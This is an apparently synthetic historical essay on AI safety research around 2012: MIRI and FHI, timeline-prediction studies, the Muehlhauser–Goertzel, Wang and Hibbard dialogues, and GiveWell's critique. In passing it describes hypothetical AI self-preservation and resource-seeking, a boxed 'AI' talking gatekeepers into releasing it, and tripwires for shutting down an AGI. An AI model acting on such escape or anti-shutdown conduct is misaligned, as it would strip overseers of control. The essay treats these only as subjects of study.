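# From predicting and debating to doing: AI safety research's turn to technical work around 2012

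## AI safety research before 2012 and the call to stop debating

AI safety research studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. In the field's early years, people who worried about machines smarter than humans mainly predicted when such machines would arrive and argued about what they would do. Around 2012, several of them began to say that this work had served its purpose. They thought the case for concern had already been made in writing, and that the field next needed proofs about AI systems and experiments on them.

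Anyone who accepts the call to stop debating and start technical work still has to say what would count as progress and who should do the work. A theorem about an idealised machine may never apply to a real one, and experiments on weak systems may teach researchers little about strong ones. Philosophers, futurists and self-taught writers had built the field, while mathematicians and working computer scientists had mostly stayed away.

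### Who made the claim, and when

The call to stop debating comes from statements that several people made between about 2011 and 2014, for reasons that only partly overlap, rather than from a single founding text.

Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, came closest to calling outright for an end to the debate, though he asked only for scientific work to supplement the philosophy. A computer scientist at the University of Louisville, he complained that most papers on the safety of intelligent machines were "purely philosophical in nature" and did little more than debate which moral code to install. He wanted practising computer scientists to get directly involved, write practical algorithms and begin running experiments. He also thought that an AI that redesigns itself should ideally produce, at every generation, a proof of its safety that outsiders can check.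 The chapter came out in 2013, but he probably wrote it at least a year earlier, because it still uses the Singularity Institute's old initials and nearly all its references date from 2011 or before.

Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013. He opened *AI Risk and Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a series of posts on strategy, with the point that nobody can try out several runaway AIs and keep the one that works best, so people would have to predict in advance how things would go. In an October 2013 conversation on MIRI's strategy, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, he said that he had moved from strategy to technical research at the start of that year. One important reason, he said, was that MIRI had to get technical work moving itself, "since no one else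 will". Another was that he expected some insights about strategy, where he still saw open questions, to come only from doing the technical work.

Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, won a Singularity Institute prize in December 2012 for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour (Hobson, 2012, *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*). Hibbard (2014) begins *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* by observing that recent research lets people define the behaviour of future AI systems with equations before anyone builds them. He was pointing to newly available tools rather than complaining about debate.

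Not everyone in the field wanted the change. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) replied to Muehlhauser's 2012 series that strategy and technical work were both necessary, and that there should possibly be more strategy for the time being. MIRI (2013) still rated further strategic research as highly valuable, if people could do it well, in the strategy statement that announced its own move towards mathematics. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists forecasting as a continuing focus of the field in both 2013 and 2014, with effort shifting towards a technical agenda in 2014. "Stop debating" therefore simplifies the position of those who called for the change, who asked over about three years for a different division of effort.

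### AGI, the intelligence explosion and Friendly AI

Three ideas run through nearly all the early writing. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, pointed out that AI research had started with this aim in the 1950s, but that nearly all work had since gone into specialised technology far removed from it. A small community of AGI researchers wanted to return to the original aim and thought that existing approaches were in principle good enough to reach it in the foreseeable future.

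The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than any human could, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could do the same again, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used the term for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems whose abilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. Much of the argument depends on the speed of this change, which people who accepted the rest of the argument disagreed about. Writers also called the expected break the technological singularity, and the Singularity Institute took its name from that term.

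That Institute's answer was Friendly AI, a term its co-founder and main researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, used for an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. In a 2013 statement, MIRI defined it as a "stably self-improving AI with humane values". Stability matters because a system that rewrites itself many times has to keep its values through every rewrite.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) retells the period's main arguments for why a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. His example was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which it does best by turning the Earth into a factory and stopping anyone who interferes. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that systems with very different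 goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping their goals unchanged. A system could behave in these ways without malice if it was good at pursuing a goal that somebody had specified carelessly.

These ideas also help explain why the field relied so heavily on prediction and argument. If the first AGI might improve itself beyond human control, engineers could not build one, watch it fail and fix the next version. They would have to get the first one right, and in the 2000s researchers prepared for that mostly by thinking about it.

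### The field from 2000 to 2012

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Its original stated mission was to build a Friendly, self-improving AI. The mission changed in 2007, and Timelines Wiki describes a longer shift from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. For years the Institute did little beyond supporting Yudkowsky's own research. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were important early funders, and the community around the Institute had close ties to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to extend human abilities through technology.

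Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005. It had the standing of a university and a wider brief than AI, covering nuclear war, synthetic biology and other threats to humanity. Its staff were less certain about AI than the Institute's. The FHI researcher who answered Muehlhauser in 2012 recalled that colleagues had assigned probabilities of between 20% and 80% to each of a string of steps (AGI this century, then an intelligence explosion, then disaster), and that the product was about 10–20%. He was quoting from memory and could not find the figures, but his account still shows that estimates in this field came from a few informed people multiplying their guesses.

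Much of the discussion happened online. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily on reasoning, decision-making and AI. LessWrong, a forum where amateurs and professionals argued about the same subjects, later grew out of his posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how sudden an intelligence explosion would be, first in long exchanges of posts and then live in 2011. The collected text of their debate is more than 490 pages long.

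The Institute had also held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, since 2006. MIRI later credited its outreach, particularly the Summit, with bringing its mission to thousands of people. Academic philosophers and computer scientists had separately built up the machine ethics literature that Yampolskiy found so unhelpful. It dealt with how to make robots and programs behave morally.

Between 2005 and 2007, Yudkowsky and a few collaborators did technical work on decision theory and on the limits of a system's reasoning about itself. They published almost none of it, partly because they feared speeding up AGI before safety had caught up, so outsiders could not check the work or build on it. The Institute was also late to publish in journals and academic books. In March 2012, it had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming for that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011. The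 closest thing to an experiment was a role-playing game that involved no actual AI. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box, and another person played the gatekeeper who had to keep it there. Timelines Wiki lists three such games between 2002 and 2005. The gatekeeper let the AI out in all three, which may be a fair warning about human gatekeepers.

A conference on the impacts and risks of AGI, which FHI held in Oxford on 10 and 11 December 2012, shows the state of the field at the time. It came straight after the AGI researchers' annual meeting, and most of that meeting's roughly 150 participants stayed on. In *Conference to examine dangers of artificial intelligence*, published beforehand, the University of Oxford quoted Bostrom's warning that safety and ethics "cannot be sprinkled on later". The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11, and nine papers appeared in the journal issue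 that followed. By Müller's account, two of the nine concerned prediction and five dealt with ways to make general AI safer or more ethical. Of the other two, one discussed the moral status of emulated brains, and the other, by Omohundro, called for formal methods that prove systems safe.

The call for papers had asked how to ensure rigour in "this non-experimental academic field". Müller, who co-organised the event and edited the special issue, was not sure that anyone could. He wrote in the issue that researchers knew so little about the object of study that their work risked looking "more like theological speculation than like science". This concern helps explain why proofs and experiments had begun to look attractive.

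### Three kinds of research, and what each method can establish

In its 2013 statement, MIRI divided its past work into three kinds of research. Expository research clearly explains ideas that experts already hold but have left in conversations or mailing list archives, as in Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter on the intelligence explosion. Strategic research, which includes forecasting, examines how technologies will develop and which actions available today look most promising. Friendly AI research addresses the design problem itself, which MIRI divided into "philosophy problems" that nobody can yet state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values, and "math problems" that a mathematician could start working on. In its review of 2013, MIRI (2014) kept these categories but slightly widened expository research to include explanations of Friendly AI results as well as strategic ones.

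This scheme does not include experiments on working AI systems. Yampolskiy wanted both proofs and experiments, whereas the organisation that turned most clearly to technical work was planning for proofs.

The difference between the methods matters because they establish different things. Omohundro's example, which Müller summarises, illustrates this with a program whose only goal is to win at chess, and which turns to robbing banks and breaking into computers because more resources would help it win.

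A prediction about AI says when programs with some capability will exist. If it names a date and a clear event, people can eventually check it, and a forecaster with a good record earns some trust. Until then, it establishes little beyond what the forecaster believes. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that experts' dates for human-level AI disagreed widely and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) concluded that people should admit they do not know the date and plan accordingly.

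An argument would show that the danger follows from certain premises: the program pursues its goal single-mindedly, it is intelligent enough to recognize that resources help, and nothing in the goal forbids theft. This can be enough to justify action. Müller reasoned that nobody would board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing, so even a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction is reason to do the research. But such an argument cannot establish that the chance is 3%, or that real systems will fit its premises. Müller doubted that a superintelligence must be an agent with goals.

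A proof would show that no program of a stated design ever robs a bank, whatever its situation. Because it would cover every case, including those nobody had thought of, it appealed to people who expected only one attempt. The guarantee would hold only if the proof's assumptions did. Yampolskiy acknowledged that a short circuit could introduce a fault after the design was complete, and that some people thought the problem of safe self-improvement unsolvable. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, considered any guarantee of friendliness unlikely and proposed looking for ways to improve the odds instead.

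An experiment would run an actual chess program and record what it does. Unlike the other methods, it can surprise everyone, because the result does not depend on the experimenter having framed the problem correctly. But it establishes only how one system behaved under the test conditions. In a post on safety engineering, MIRI (2014) quoted engineers who had concluded that testing every state and input of a complex autonomous system was becoming impossible. Friendly AI research had a more basic problem, because there was no AGI to test. The FHI researcher who wanted more strategy considered this a drawback of the whole approach, which depended on getting the theory right with no chance to try it out.

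Yampolskiy proposed getting around this by building limited AI systems and experimenting on them. The suggestion was reasonable, but researchers had little to experiment on yet. The deep learning revolution would provide many such systems. Burden and colleagues date it to 2012 and describe safety work before 2014 as largely theoretical.

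## Why predictions and debates were not settling questions

By 2012, people had been predicting human-level AI for about sixty years, and the Singularity Institute had been warning of its dangers for several. A study that year of predictions that gave dates, and a series of written dialogues the same year between Muehlhauser and AGI researchers, show how much predicting and debating had settled.

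### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute and collected 257 predictions about AI, the earliest from 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when a machine would match human cognitive abilities. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute analysed those 95 in *How We’re Predicting AI*.

The predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% probability, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone had predicted only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it. He had to guess whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later reviewed the same data in its *MIRI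 AI Predictions Dataset*, which gives the example of two people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's method could put them 50 years apart.

Even allowing for that, the predicted dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven dates fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular explanations for bad forecasts. Under one, the so-called Maes-Garreau law, people predict that AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of it, so they rejected this explanation.

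*How We're Predicting AI* found more support for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, close enough to make the work seem worthwhile but too far off for anyone to be proved wrong during their current career. Of the 62 predictions it counted as expert, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 it counted as non-expert. The paper also examined 15 predictions whose dates had passed without AI arriving, and these had named similar distances into the future. It concluded that experts added nothing to timeline forecasts and that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

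The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because the failed group was bound to contain few long-range predictions. A prediction made in 1975 that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, could not yet have failed. Fifteen cases is also a small sample for judging the shape of a distribution.

### Feedback, grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala also had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Psychologists had found that experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, when they agree about what they are looking at and, above all, when they soon learn whether they were right. People who predict the date of AGI have almost none of these advantages, since nobody has built an AGI and most forecasters wait decades for any feedback. The only factor that *How We're Predicting AI* rated as clearly favourable was that everybody expects some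 errors.

The paper also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from enough people working for long enough. Video game studios can predict release dates reasonably well, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work, because they have finished similar projects before. Insight is an unexpected new idea. Mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from the nineteenth century, even though they know exactly what they need to prove. AI researchers in 2012 did not know which ideas they were missing, or how many.

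A typical forecast estimated when computers would match the brain in operations per second and predicted AI for about that year. Forecasters could extrapolate hardware trends with some confidence, but they often assumed, without defending the assumption, that AI would require no further insight once the hardware existed.

Whole-brain emulation, the proposal to scan a brain in thin slices and simulate it on a computer, was an exception. Its proponents had divided the project into stages and explained why it needed hard work more than new discoveries. But when Anders Sandberg of FHI simulated possible arrival dates under three scenarios, the results still spread over the whole century. In his 2012 Singularity Summit talk, *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong argued that other forecasts should be at least as uncertain as this one, which he considered the best available. His own 80% range for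 AGI ran from 5 to 100 years. That range gives some reason to start safety work immediately, because it includes dates only five years away, but it does not help anyone choose between a plan for 2020 and a plan for 2080.

### What survived the re-analysis

Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The public data recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer, but not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the predictions with this label as expert and the rest as non-expert. The label appeared on 62 predictions and not on the other 33, which matches their counts of expert and non-expert predictions.

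The expert label is a poor guide to expertise. An AI researcher who argued from a model could be classed as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong gave Grace new figures that sorted the forecasters by field, but warned that the data were very sparse.

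| Forecasters | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and other AI researchers differed in when they expected AI. AI Impacts also found this difference after it removed duplicates, survey summaries and some other unsuitable entries from a set of predictions and added a few missing ones, leaving 65. Among predictions from 2000 onwards, the median AGI researcher thought AI more likely than not by 2033, while the median for other AI researchers was 2051.

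AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that AGI researchers may have predicted earlier dates than others because people who already think AGI is near are more likely to choose a career in it. Their forecasts would then be early even if their work had taught them nothing about dates. AI Impacts thought this bias could amount to decades but could not rule out real expertise as the cause of the gap.

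The other findings held up better. Using different methods, AI Impacts found almost no correlation between people's ages and how far ahead they placed AI (r = −0.017), which counts against the Maes-Garreau law. Predictions from before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years away, as Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with failed predictions would suggest, although six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. Armstrong still saw the cluster at around 20 years in every group except "others", but he had widened the window to 10–25 years, and only about a quarter of the AI researchers outside AGI gave dates inside it.

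In a post titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) argued that the overall conclusion still stood because experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed and the psychology of expertise gave little reason to hope for better. This seems right. These three points are enough to distrust any single date, and they support MIRI's advice from December 2012 that people should admit they do not know when AGI will arrive. But they do not show that an AI researcher's guess is worth no more than a journalist's, which the flawed comparison had seemed to show.

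### Predictions about behaviour

In his Summit talk, Armstrong said that philosophers could offer some useful ideas about what AGIs would be like, even though nobody could say when they would arrive. But the philosophers' claims usually had to be narrowed first. For example, Hubert Dreyfus had argued in the 1960s that computers could not cope with ambiguity. Armstrong said that this claim becomes reasonable and true if one adds "using the AI methods of 1965".

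*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compared Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who had expected to get most of the way to human-level AI in a few months. The organisers were insiders and Dreyfus was not, so any reasonable person at the time should have trusted the organisers, but Dreyfus turned out to be far closer to the truth. This is some evidence for philosophical prediction, but it does not help much in deciding which philosopher to believe before the results are in. Volunteers who checked predictions that the futurist Kurzweil had made in a 1999 book found them surprisingly good, although his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

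Armstrong considered the claim he named after Omohundro and Yudkowsky the most useful of the philosophical claims. Its strong form is that highly intelligent AGIs will generally behave dangerously. Armstrong narrowed this to the claim that many AGI designs have the potential for unexpected dangerous behaviour, and added that programmers should be able to convince moderate sceptics that their design is safe. Armstrong and colleagues also judged Omohundro's predictions to be much better as warnings of what could happen than as statements of what must happen.

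Weakening a claim makes it more likely to be true, but it rules out fewer possible futures, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. "Many designs could be dangerous" is compatible with both a 1% and a 90% chance of disaster. Much of the argument in Muehlhauser's dialogues was about how likely disaster was.

### Goertzel and Wang

Muehlhauser's dialogues should have been a good setting for resolving disagreements by argument. Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard all accepted, with some reservations, that AGI was likely this century, that it posed serious risks and that making it go well would take careful effort. They were also AGI researchers, so he did not have to explain the subject to them.

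*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began in January with a dispute about how to reason. Muehlhauser treated logic, probability theory and decision theory as ideals that finite minds should try to approximate. Goertzel, who ran an AGI company and was building a system called OpenCog, objected that the mathematical arguments for probability theory assume unlimited computing power, and that nobody had proved which method is best for a mind with very little computing power.

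When he and Muehlhauser discussed AI risk, Goertzel attacked what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness would almost certainly kill everyone. He complained that the Institute had never written out a clear argument for it. Muehlhauser said that he too wished the Institute had set out its major positions formally, and that someone could have done so ten years earlier. This counts against the view that the case for concern was already complete, because critics were still waiting for the argument behind at least one of the Institute's central claims.

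*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) discusses Bostrom's version of Omohundro's argument, which holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for a "wide range" of final goals. Goertzel replied that a wide range does not mean nearly all final goals, and that Bostrom had shown little about the AGIs people would build. Muehlhauser answered that a superhuman planner would get around any rules that kept it from pursuing such intermediate goals. He also asked why a machine would ever decide that its own final goal was stupid and change it. Goertzel doubted that "optimising" would be a useful description of what a superhuman mind does. On 1 May, Muehlhauser said that the dialogue had reached "diminishing marginal returns" and gave Goertzel the last word.

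Goertzel observed that he and the Institute's staff both believed much more than they could demonstrate. "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition," he wrote. The staff felt sure that AGI would be deadly by default, and he felt sure that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but each side could argue only that its prediction might plausibly come true.

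He also pointed out that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, whereas stopping someone else's takes either an extremely strong argument or a great deal of public hysteria. A stalemate therefore favored the people building AGI. More plausible arguments would not be enough to slow them down, which gave the Institute a practical reason to look for something closer to proof.

Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, doubted that proofs could establish an AI system's safety. In his April exchange with Muehlhauser, he described intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and argued that nobody could guarantee the safety of a system that works under those conditions. Using logic or probability theory in its design would not help much, he said, because people wanted empirical conclusions about the system, and only theorems can be proved. He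 did not see what safety researchers could do without intelligent systems to work with, perhaps "baby AGIs". Muehlhauser replied that most of the open problems on his list, such as working out what humans want, did not require one.

Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) ended their exchange without agreeing. Wang wrote that they had made their different beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would not be an efficient use of time. They had at least established that they disagreed about whether researchers could learn anything useful about AGI safety before they had an AGI to study.

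### Hibbard on learning human values

The exchange with Hibbard ran from April to July and went deeper into a single technical question than the other two. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard observed that people learn what others value by spending a long time close to them, so machines much more intelligent than people should be able to do the same. He was more worried about an AI that understood the values of its rich and powerful owners perfectly and dominated everybody else on their behalf.

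Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligent machine could learn human values, if the idea of learning and maximising them made sense at all. But he argued that "capability does not imply motivation", so a machine might understand what people want and still pursue something else. He thought vast numbers of possible goals would lead such a machine to wipe out humanity. He compared getting the first superintelligent machine to adopt human values with making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. He illustrated the danger with a genie that enforces a utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome) literally and for ever. If someone tells it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can enjoy one endlessly repeating experience.

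On 20 April, Hibbard replied that pleasure was a bad summary of human values, and that any summary a person could write down would be inaccurate. He thought machines should learn values from data, because programs that learned language statistically from large amounts of real usage had overtaken the rules linguists had spent generations writing. He admitted that turning people's preferences into a utility function would be tricky, since they are inconsistent, change over time and differ between people. But he argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so an AI with an accurate model of human values would not exterminate people to use their atoms.

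This answers a slightly different question from the one Muehlhauser had asked. Hibbard's conclusion looks sound if the AI's utility function already models human values accurately, but Muehlhauser wanted to know how anyone would build a machine that had such a function and acted on it. When he asked again why Hibbard was less worried, Hibbard attributed this to their "different intuitions" and said that he had no proof of a solution but would publish one if he did.

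That was on 23 April, and their discussion continued for more than two months. Muehlhauser explained that people do not yet know what they mean by "learn human values and maximise their satisfaction", which is a deeper difficulty than writing precise code. He asked whether people with severe brain injuries or uploaded minds would count as human, and whether values are the reward signals in the brain or what people would want after long reflection. Hibbard returned to extinction and said he thought a broad range of solutions to these problems would rule it out.

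Muehlhauser raised three objections to this. Most people think some fates are worse than death. Some philosophers think extinction would be better than the present state of the world, at least if painless. And a very powerful machine that takes its instructions literally could still find a disastrous way to follow them, even if its utility function gave extinction a very low score. Hibbard partly conceded. He changed the lowest possible value to nearly the lowest and dropped the word "broad", then asked how narrow the target actually was for a utility function that avoids extinction.

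Muehlhauser did not really answer. He pointed to other futures that people would hate, such as one in which machines keep them permanently drugged into happiness, and said he was still unsure how much he and Hibbard disagreed. On 7 July, Hibbard wrote that they had both expressed their views reasonably clearly and that he was happy to stop. One reader commented that they had been talking past each other. The reader thought Hibbard was right that an intelligent machine could learn human values, even if only to manipulate people, and that the hard part was giving it the goal of satisfying those values.

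### Whether argument had run out

These exchanges made some progress. Hibbard weakened a premise under pressure, and the discussion separated the ability to learn values from the motivation to act on them. It also raised a good question about how much room for error a designer would have. But neither man had a theory of how such a machine would work, so they could only compare intuitions about the answer.

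The intuitions could themselves be hard to identify. A commenter on *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, a LessWrong post about Goertzel's closing remarks, thought that Muehlhauser had not quite understood Goertzel's position and that other readers had misunderstood it as a result. The commenter argued that people first had to find out what their opponents' intuitions were and could not do so reliably. A better conversation might have helped. Muehlhauser's dialogues were public letters between busy people, so their failure to reach agreement is weak evidence that agreement was impossible.

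Hanson and Yudkowsky knew each other's views well and argued at book length about the speed of an intelligence explosion. Yet one reader of the Muehlhauser and Hibbard dialogue cited the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate as proof that it is really hard to find the root cause of such a disagreement.

Hanson also had a model that treated the major changes in human history, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, as a series, and used their timing to predict the date and speed of the next one. Armstrong and colleagues tested the model by imagining small changes to the past, such as Europe having little coal and industry arriving much later. If such accidents could easily have altered the dates, it is hard to see why the dates should help predict when an AI revolution will happen. Armstrong and colleagues had identified an assumption behind Hanson's prediction that historians might be able to help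 assess, though they did not claim to have refuted him.

A much later project tested whether more time and better organisation could settle what these debates had not. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the participants spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Many of the participants whose views had moved did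 not attribute the change to the arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. The discussion also made clear where they disagreed. The two groups gave fairly similar odds that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics, but the worried expected the danger much sooner. The worried also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics generally distrusted.

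Both groups said they would respond to evidence about real systems. One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether, by 2030, an independent testing group would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Finding such abilities would make the sceptics more worried, and not finding them would reassure the other side. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

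## The decision of 2012–13 to concentrate on mathematics

While Muehlhauser was debating AGI researchers about the danger, possible donors were asking what the Singularity Institute had produced. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked in the most detail. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Institute.

### Complaints about output

On 10 May 2011, Karnofsky spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, one of the Institute's funders. Their jointly edited transcript, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), begins with Karnofsky asking whether the Institute had written any papers or made any tools that were likely to help keep AI friendly. Tallinn said he did not know its research well, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He agreed that tools would be more valuable than awareness. One tool he hoped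 for was a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut down an AGI if its behaviour departed from what people expected.

Karnofsky doubted that this team could build such tools yet. The attempt seemed to him "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn thought there was at least a 10% chance that an AGI disaster would kill everyone, so he compared his situation to having a terminal disease, where doing nothing would be much worse than starting too early. He also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associate with defusing one might set it off. Karnofsky thought that people who know nothing about bombs should work on other important problems.

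He also suggested that the Institute test itself by making something useful along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software, since staff who understood AGI unusually well should be able to do so. Tallinn compared this to demanding that a cure for a fatal disease also have some other application. He vouched for the staff's intelligence as someone who had programmed for most of his life, but he did not point to any technical accomplishments of theirs.

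Readers of LessWrong were asking similar questions by July 2011. *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, a post named with the Institute's initials at the time, quotes a plan from 2007. The Institute had wanted to hire two researchers to make an existing learning program, MOSES, improve its own way of learning, and to develop mathematics for analysing self-improving AIs. The poster asked whether anything had come of the plan, and what the Institute, by then ten years old, still needed before it could start on Friendly AI.

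A former visiting fellow answered that the experiments had been Ben Goertzel's project when he was the Institute's director of research, and that the Institute had dropped them after he left. The people now in charge considered practical experiments too unsafe. Muehlhauser wrote that the most exciting developments in years were under way but he could not describe them yet. One reader offered the Institute $500 if he would give a date accurate to within a few weeks, and another $500 if the developments arrived on time.

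### Karnofsky's critique of May 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained to LessWrong readers why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for donors, but that people who cared about the Institute's mission would do more for it at the time by withholding their money.

Karnofsky first warned against relying on theory alone. He imagined that the Institute had designed a superintelligent AI, written a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument, and switched the machine on. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who compared the problem to cryptography. Cryptographers have spent decades trying to prove that their schemes are secure, yet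 some of the proofs still turn out to be wrong or to use a wrong definition of security. Karnofsky added that an AI with the right goals could still have a faulty model of the world, and that nobody might notice until it had already changed a great deal. He argued that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them.

His best-known objection was that the Institute had overlooked the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Nearly all existing software can work like this, so Karnofsky expected that AGI could too. People could then use a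 tool AGI to study how to design safe agents, which would probably make any earlier theory of Friendliness obsolete.

Karnofsky also found the Institute's scenario too specific. It seemed to require a sudden jump to AGI, whereas specialised programs were already overtaking people in one field after another. Such programs might change the world so much that a theory written in 2012 would no longer apply. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. This figure was a guess, much like the Institute's own. So was his figure for disaster, for which he admitted he had no tight argument.

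The rest of the critique concerned the organisation. Its staff published little and seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or theory. Yudkowsky, for example, appeared to be concentrating on popular books. The staff also seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but they lacked the achievements Karnofsky would expect of such people. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, whose budget that year was $541,080.

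Karnofsky listed several things that could change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies if the Institute formally authorised them. He wanted achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as a harmless but commercially useful invention. It would also help if prominent supporters such as Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil said publicly that they agreed with the Institute's specific arguments, since what he had heard from them suggested that they did not.

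### The Institute's replies

Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique and agreed with much of it. He said Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or mistaken for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained. He authorised three replies totalling 13,940 words, a little over a quarter of the allowance.

In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser listed the Institute's improvements since September 2011. It now had a strategic plan, a donor database and several people watching its bank accounts. Muehlhauser had no previous management experience, and he said that many of these measures came directly from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he started as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate. He now thought that the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

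Yudkowsky answered the objection about tools in June. He argued that the simple word "display" hid most of the difficulty. A chess computer can show which pawn to move, but its full explanation is a tree of billions of possible moves. A tool AGI would have to select what to show people, and programmers would have to specify what makes an explanation good. If someone asked such a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, it might confidently predict certain death, because the disease would be gone at no cost if the patient then committed suicide. Yudkowsky concluded that people would need the same specialists to judge the safety of a tool as that of an agent.

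He also denied that anyone at the Institute thought a proof would guarantee safety. He thought things might turn out well if programmers proved that an AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself, but that disaster was certain without any proofs. He expected most of the safety to come from choosing the right thing to prove. This corrects a common misunderstanding, but it does not address Karnofsky's main worry about how people would discover that they had proved the wrong thing.

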